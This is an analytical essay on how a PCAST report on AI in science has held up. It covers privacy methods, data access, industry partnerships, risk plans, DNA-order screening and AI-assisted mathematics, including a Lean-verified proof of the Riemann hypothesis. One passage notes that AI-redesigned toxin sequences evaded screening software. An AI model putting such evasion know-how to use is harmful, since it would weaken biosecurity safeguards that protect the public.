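The mathematical guarantee applies to two versions of the data, one with a particular person's record and one without it. The probability that the agency publishes any given result can differ between the two versions by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, and a smaller ε means more privacy. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the most common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. In the example, ε is 0.5 and the factor is about 1.65.

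This protection weakens with repeated use. If the agency answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get very close to the true count. The agency therefore has to limit how much information it releases in total.

PCAST also recommended federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the changes to the model, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. It conceded that none of these methods gives perfect privacy. They can't replace a secure data centre for studies like the tax audit study, where researchers need to explore individual records before they know what to ask.

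Since 2025 the government has spent more on making scientific data usable. NSF awarded $83 million in July 2026 to projects that connect data with computing and AI tools. In August it announced $24.5 million over five years for the National Data Platform, which Bruch (2026) describes as a way to find and analyse data wherever it is stored. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill on voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their data for training AI, on the same day it approved the CREATE AI Act. An amendment requires the guidelines to fit existing privacy laws. These efforts are close to PCAST's long-term goal of turning raw federal data into well-organised collections, but do much less to give researchers wider access to confidential records.

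Meanwhile, some federal data has become harder to get, which makes tools for sharing data less useful. Early in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed public health data from its website, and a federal judge ordered it to restore the data. That May the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of billion-dollar weather disasters, the sort of record PCAST wanted researchers to use to predict losses. Climate Central, a non-profit, later took over the work. The president's 2027 budget would keep only one of the National Center for Education Statistics' long-term studies, according to AERA, which represents education researchers.

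### Working with companies

PCAST suggested in its third recommendation, on joint research, that universities, companies and public laboratories could build public data sets, foundation models that combine several types of data, and new hardware for quantum computers. Funding agencies might have to change their rules on which researchers they can support. PCAST also warned that a company's commercial incentives might not fit a project's public aims, and said that the partners should settle intellectual property and licensing at the start.

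Suppose a university and a company train a model on hospital scans, with the company supplying the computing. The university expects to publish the model and the company expects to sell it. If they have no agreement, they will discover the conflict when the model is finished. By then, the company will probably hold the model and have better lawyers to argue its case.

The government has embraced this kind of collaboration. Companies are partners in NAIRR and the hubs, and in December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on the Genesis Mission. Trump's order for the mission also called for clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, much as PCAST had advised. How well these policies protect the public will depend on the individual contracts.

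But collaboration can also deepen the dependence PCAST warned about. Much of the private help for the NAIRR pilot came as free services from companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA, both of which had executives in PCAST's working group. Scientists get computing they would otherwise lack, but the company decides what to offer and for how long, and researchers who build their projects around its tools may find it hard to switch. The Task Force had planned for at least 18 suppliers and a limit of $200 million on any single award, so that NAIRR would not rely on one supplier. NSF would have more power to insist on such variety if it were paying for the computing.

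## What did it ask of scientists who use AI, and does its view of human-AI teams still fit?

In its last two recommendations, PCAST asked researchers to plan for the risks of AI before a project begins and funding agencies to try new ways of combining people and AI. The written risk plans lost much of their political backing within nine months. The council's view of human-AI teams has held up better in laboratory science than in mathematics, where AI now supplies some of the central ideas.

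### Plans for responsible use

PCAST advised agencies to consider requiring a responsible AI use plan from researchers who use AI. Applicants would list the risks, such as bias, leaks of sensitive information, results that nobody can explain or reproduce, and harmful applications. They would also explain how they will reduce each risk and how people will supervise anything automated. Agencies could combine this plan with the data management plans they already require. In those data management plans, applicants would also have to name any AI tool that generates or processes their data.

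Suppose a hospital team wants to know why patients miss appointments after surgery, and intends to have an AI model read 50,000 clinic notes. Its plan might contain these entries:

- The model may misread notes about patients who speak little English. Before the study, two nurses will classify 1,000 notes by hand, 250 from each of four language groups, and the team will publish the model's error rate for each group.
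- The notes contain private details, so the team will run an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers.
- The team will keep a copy of the model and publish its instructions, so that others can repeat the work.
- A hospital could use the findings to refuse appointments to people it expects to miss them. The team will publish results for groups only.
- A nurse will check 100 randomly chosen notes each week and stop the run if the model has misread more than ten.
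- The team will test its software on 5,000 invented notes, each with a permanent label in the file.

As the first entry shows, it helps to do this early because the team has to budget for the nurses' time before it applies for funding. With 250 notes, the team can measure a 10% error rate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to reveal a model that does far worse for one group.

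To limit paperwork, PCAST wanted agencies to list the main risks and offer sample procedures for handling them. This would help small teams, but it would also let busy applicants paste in the standard answers. PCAST did not say who would check that teams followed the procedures.

The label is meant to prevent anyone from later mistaking the invented notes for real ones. PCAST also wanted NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support research on tools that distinguish synthetic data from real data. Such tools would help if a label were lost.

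AI can do some of the checking itself. At the April meeting, the computer scientist William Press described asking a language model to write code for analysing census data. When he asked how he could tell whether the code introduced bias, the model wrote a second program to look for it. According to PCAST's minutes, Press thought AI tools could check their own work without the pride of ownership a person would have. This is an easy first test, but both programs could contain the same mistake about the data, so the hospital team would still need its nurses.

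### What became of the rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. PCAST had suggested basing the plans on two frameworks, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Blueprint was a non-binding statement by the Biden White House, so it had little force once Biden left. The NIST framework was also voluntary, but Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law and it did not depend on the order. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Researchers could still use the framework to write a sound plan.

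The best-known AI rules at the two main research funders deal with a different problem, the use of AI to write and review grant proposals. In December 2023 NSF began encouraging applicants to say whether and how they had used generative AI to prepare a proposal, and barred reviewers from uploading proposals to unapproved AI tools. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be an applicant's original ideas. It also limited each lead scientist to six applications a year, after finding that AI tools had helped some submit more than 40 in a single round. NIH's experience supports PCAST's warning that people who can write faster may simply write more.

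But these rules are mainly about who wrote the application and who reads it. A scientist can write a proposal without AI and still plan to use AI carelessly in the study, a problem PCAST's plans would have dealt with.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

For research that could produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin, PCAST called for screening, monitoring and a prompt response to problems, as well as a plan. At the April meeting, Horvitz said that the White House and NIST would look at new ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

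DNA orders are a good place for a safeguard, because a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Many laboratories buy the DNA they need to do so from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. On the day PCAST published its report, the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

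AI can weaken this check by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work. In computer tests reported in *Science* in October 2025, Horvitz and colleagues found that existing screening software missed many such redesigns. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This was a big improvement, but an attacker might need only one of the 3% it still missed.

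### The case for AI-assisted science

PCAST wrote that research "will (and should) continue to be directed by" human scientists. Later evidence can test the first claim, which is a forecast about ability, but the claim that humans should be in charge is a judgement that could be right even if AI became the better scientist.

The forecast was based on the idea that people and AI have different strengths. AI can search enormous data sets without tiring, while people can draw conclusions from a few examples, plan strategically and coordinate with one another. PCAST described the AI of 2024 as "still quite weak" at creativity, analysis and high-level strategy, and far too unreliable to run continuously without oversight. It expected automated laboratories to need expert supervision "for decades to come".

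PCAST therefore wanted agencies to use science as a testing ground for human-AI teamwork, adapting their funding and measures of success to new kinds of project without forcing anyone to use AI. It also wanted scientists to get more credit for work that publication lists tend to leave out, such as building a good data set, writing AI software for a field or training a model with expert feedback. The advice about credit still applies whether or not people remain better at strategy, because AI needs good data and somebody has to prepare it.

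### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest test of complementarity up to 2024, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small but statistically reliable 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people without AI.

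Two of the experiments help explain the result. In one, AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people alone with 55%. Together they reached 69%, because people overruled the AI when they should have trusted it. In the other, which involved identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who were good at the task were apparently also good at judging when the AI was wrong.

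The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), highlighted the promise of teamwork in creative tasks, which are closer to research. But only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and their average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. In most of the other experiments, people made a quick decision with advice from an AI that is now old. We can learn little from this about a scientist who works with a model for months.

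The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same research and finds better teamwork in studies where participants were told after each case whether they had been right. A scientist who tests an AI's suggestions in the laboratory gets this feedback too, though slowly.

How the answers are combined also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because the two made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This supports PCAST's idea of complementary strengths, but not necessarily its idea that a person should direct, since giving the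 person the last word was the problem in the fake-review experiment.

Research projects are harder to score. Kosmos, a system that the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, can spend up to 12 hours reading papers, analysing a data set and writing a report. Independent scientists checked about 100 statements from its reports and judged 79% accurate overall, but only about 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. This gap fits PCAST's division of labour quite well, although models have improved a lot since.

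Some economists still assume a similar division. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse. Their model of how AI raises productivity assumes this, so it cannot be used to test whether it is true.

Even if AI makes each scientist more productive, science as a whole may not benefit as much. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work cited one another 22% less.

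Ambitious scientists with money may adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused the gap in output. Hao and colleagues also counted older kinds of machine learning, so much of their data predates chatbots. The narrowing they found is modest, but theirs is the first large measurement of something close to the monoculture PCAST feared. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists may crowd into those areas, which makes PCAST's advice to keep funding research without AI look wise.

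### How mathematicians can work with people and machines they don't trust

Mathematics is now the hardest test of PCAST's view. At the April meeting, Arnold said that scientists need to understand what a model is doing. Tao replied that in mathematics, formal verification can check an argument no matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Lean is the best-known tool for this. A mathematician writes both the theorem and its proof as computer code, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The person running a project therefore doesn't need to know whether a contribution came from a professor, a teenager or a chatbot. Someone still needs to check that the theorem written in code is the one the mathematicians intended.

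Tao put this to use in September 2024, when he launched the Equational Theories Project. It began with 4,694 simple laws about combining two things to get a third, such as the commutative law, x·y = y·x, and the associative law, (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). The goal was to determine, for each of about 22 million ordered pairs of laws, whether the second must be true whenever the first is.

One counterexample is enough to show that one algebraic law does not imply another. For example, if x·y is the average of x and y, the operation is commutative because the order doesn't matter. But it is not associative, since (0·0)·4 is 2 and 0·(0·4) is 1. Dozens of volunteers divided up the questions and finished in less than seven months, with Lean checking their answers.

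This was very close to the large, open collaborations that PCAST had hoped AI would make possible. But it relied mostly on older kinds of automated reasoning and computer searches. Large language models played only a small part, though their role soon grew.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers are below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of that number.

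The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. The Lean community certified it as correct a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

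A proof released the same day shows how unusual this speed is. Alessandro Masullo had written, without AI, a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft about eight hours after it went online.

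Alpöge's proof strongly supports what PCAST wrote about hallucination. Claude could make mistakes along the way because Lean would reject a finished proof that contained them. PCAST had suggested combining generative AI with expert feedback and formal verification, which is roughly how Alpöge worked. He spent months guiding Claude, first in a simpler mathematical setting and then in one where two ideas might work together.

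The proof fits PCAST's account of who would have the ideas much less well. The council expected AI to find patterns and do the tedious work while people made the inspired connections. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Other results needed less guidance. In August, Anthropic described a new result Claude had found as a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

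It is hard to call such systems weak at creativity or analysis. PCAST's description may have been accurate for the tools of 2024, but in mathematics it held for less than three years, and PCAST had used it to support a forecast about the coming decades.

PCAST also preferred AI whose conclusions people can trace and explain, which is difficult when a proof is very long or poorly written. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. In August, he announced a result in geometry with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that others would struggle with it.

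A valid Lean proof also does not show that a written argument published with it is correct. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two did not correspond.

Mathematics is also the field where AI can most easily work without supervision, because a computer can check the whole result, whereas a materials scientist still has to make the crystal and work out what it is. PCAST's forecast about automated laboratories may therefore prove more accurate than its forecast about creativity, though "decades" now looks like a very confident guess.

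### Should people still direct research?

PCAST gave little argument for its view that people should stay in charge. Its best reason was that when research affects the public, the public's priorities should help decide which questions scientists ask. That reason holds even if an AI system is good at answering questions, because this skill doesn't give it the right to choose them.

Tao (2026) has since offered another reason, in a post on 3 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where the equations break down. He wrote that an answer would not radically change weather forecasting or other practical work, where people already know how well the equations perform. The problem is valuable mainly because of what mathematicians learn by working on it. He feared that a largely AI-generated solution could appear in a form that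 "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

OpenAI announced its solution five days later, amid a dispute with Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI acted after learning of their method. OpenAI denied the allegations, Scientific American reported. Buckmaster called the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the remark in *After Math* and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" like chess.

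Tao does not object to AI in mathematics in itself. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) praised Alpöge and Buckmaster's result as "a remarkable achievement", although it had significant AI input. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the arguments, and Buckmaster had explained the main ideas to Tao over the phone. When the Riemann proof appeared, Tao ranked it and two new results on fluids by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A readable proof came first and the Riemann proof last.

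This is a strong argument for involving people in explaining results, but a weaker one for having them direct the search. Mathematicians can still study the Riemann proof, and AI may help them shorten and explain it. Many seem willing to try. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found his colleagues' reactions generally positive, even though they expect their daily work to change.

Tao's argument is also strongest when the main goal of the research is understanding. If an AI system designed a drug that cured a fatal disease, and trials showed that it was safe, few patients would want to wait until somebody understood how the system designed it. They would have more reason to care who chose the disease and who could stop the system if it began designing something else.
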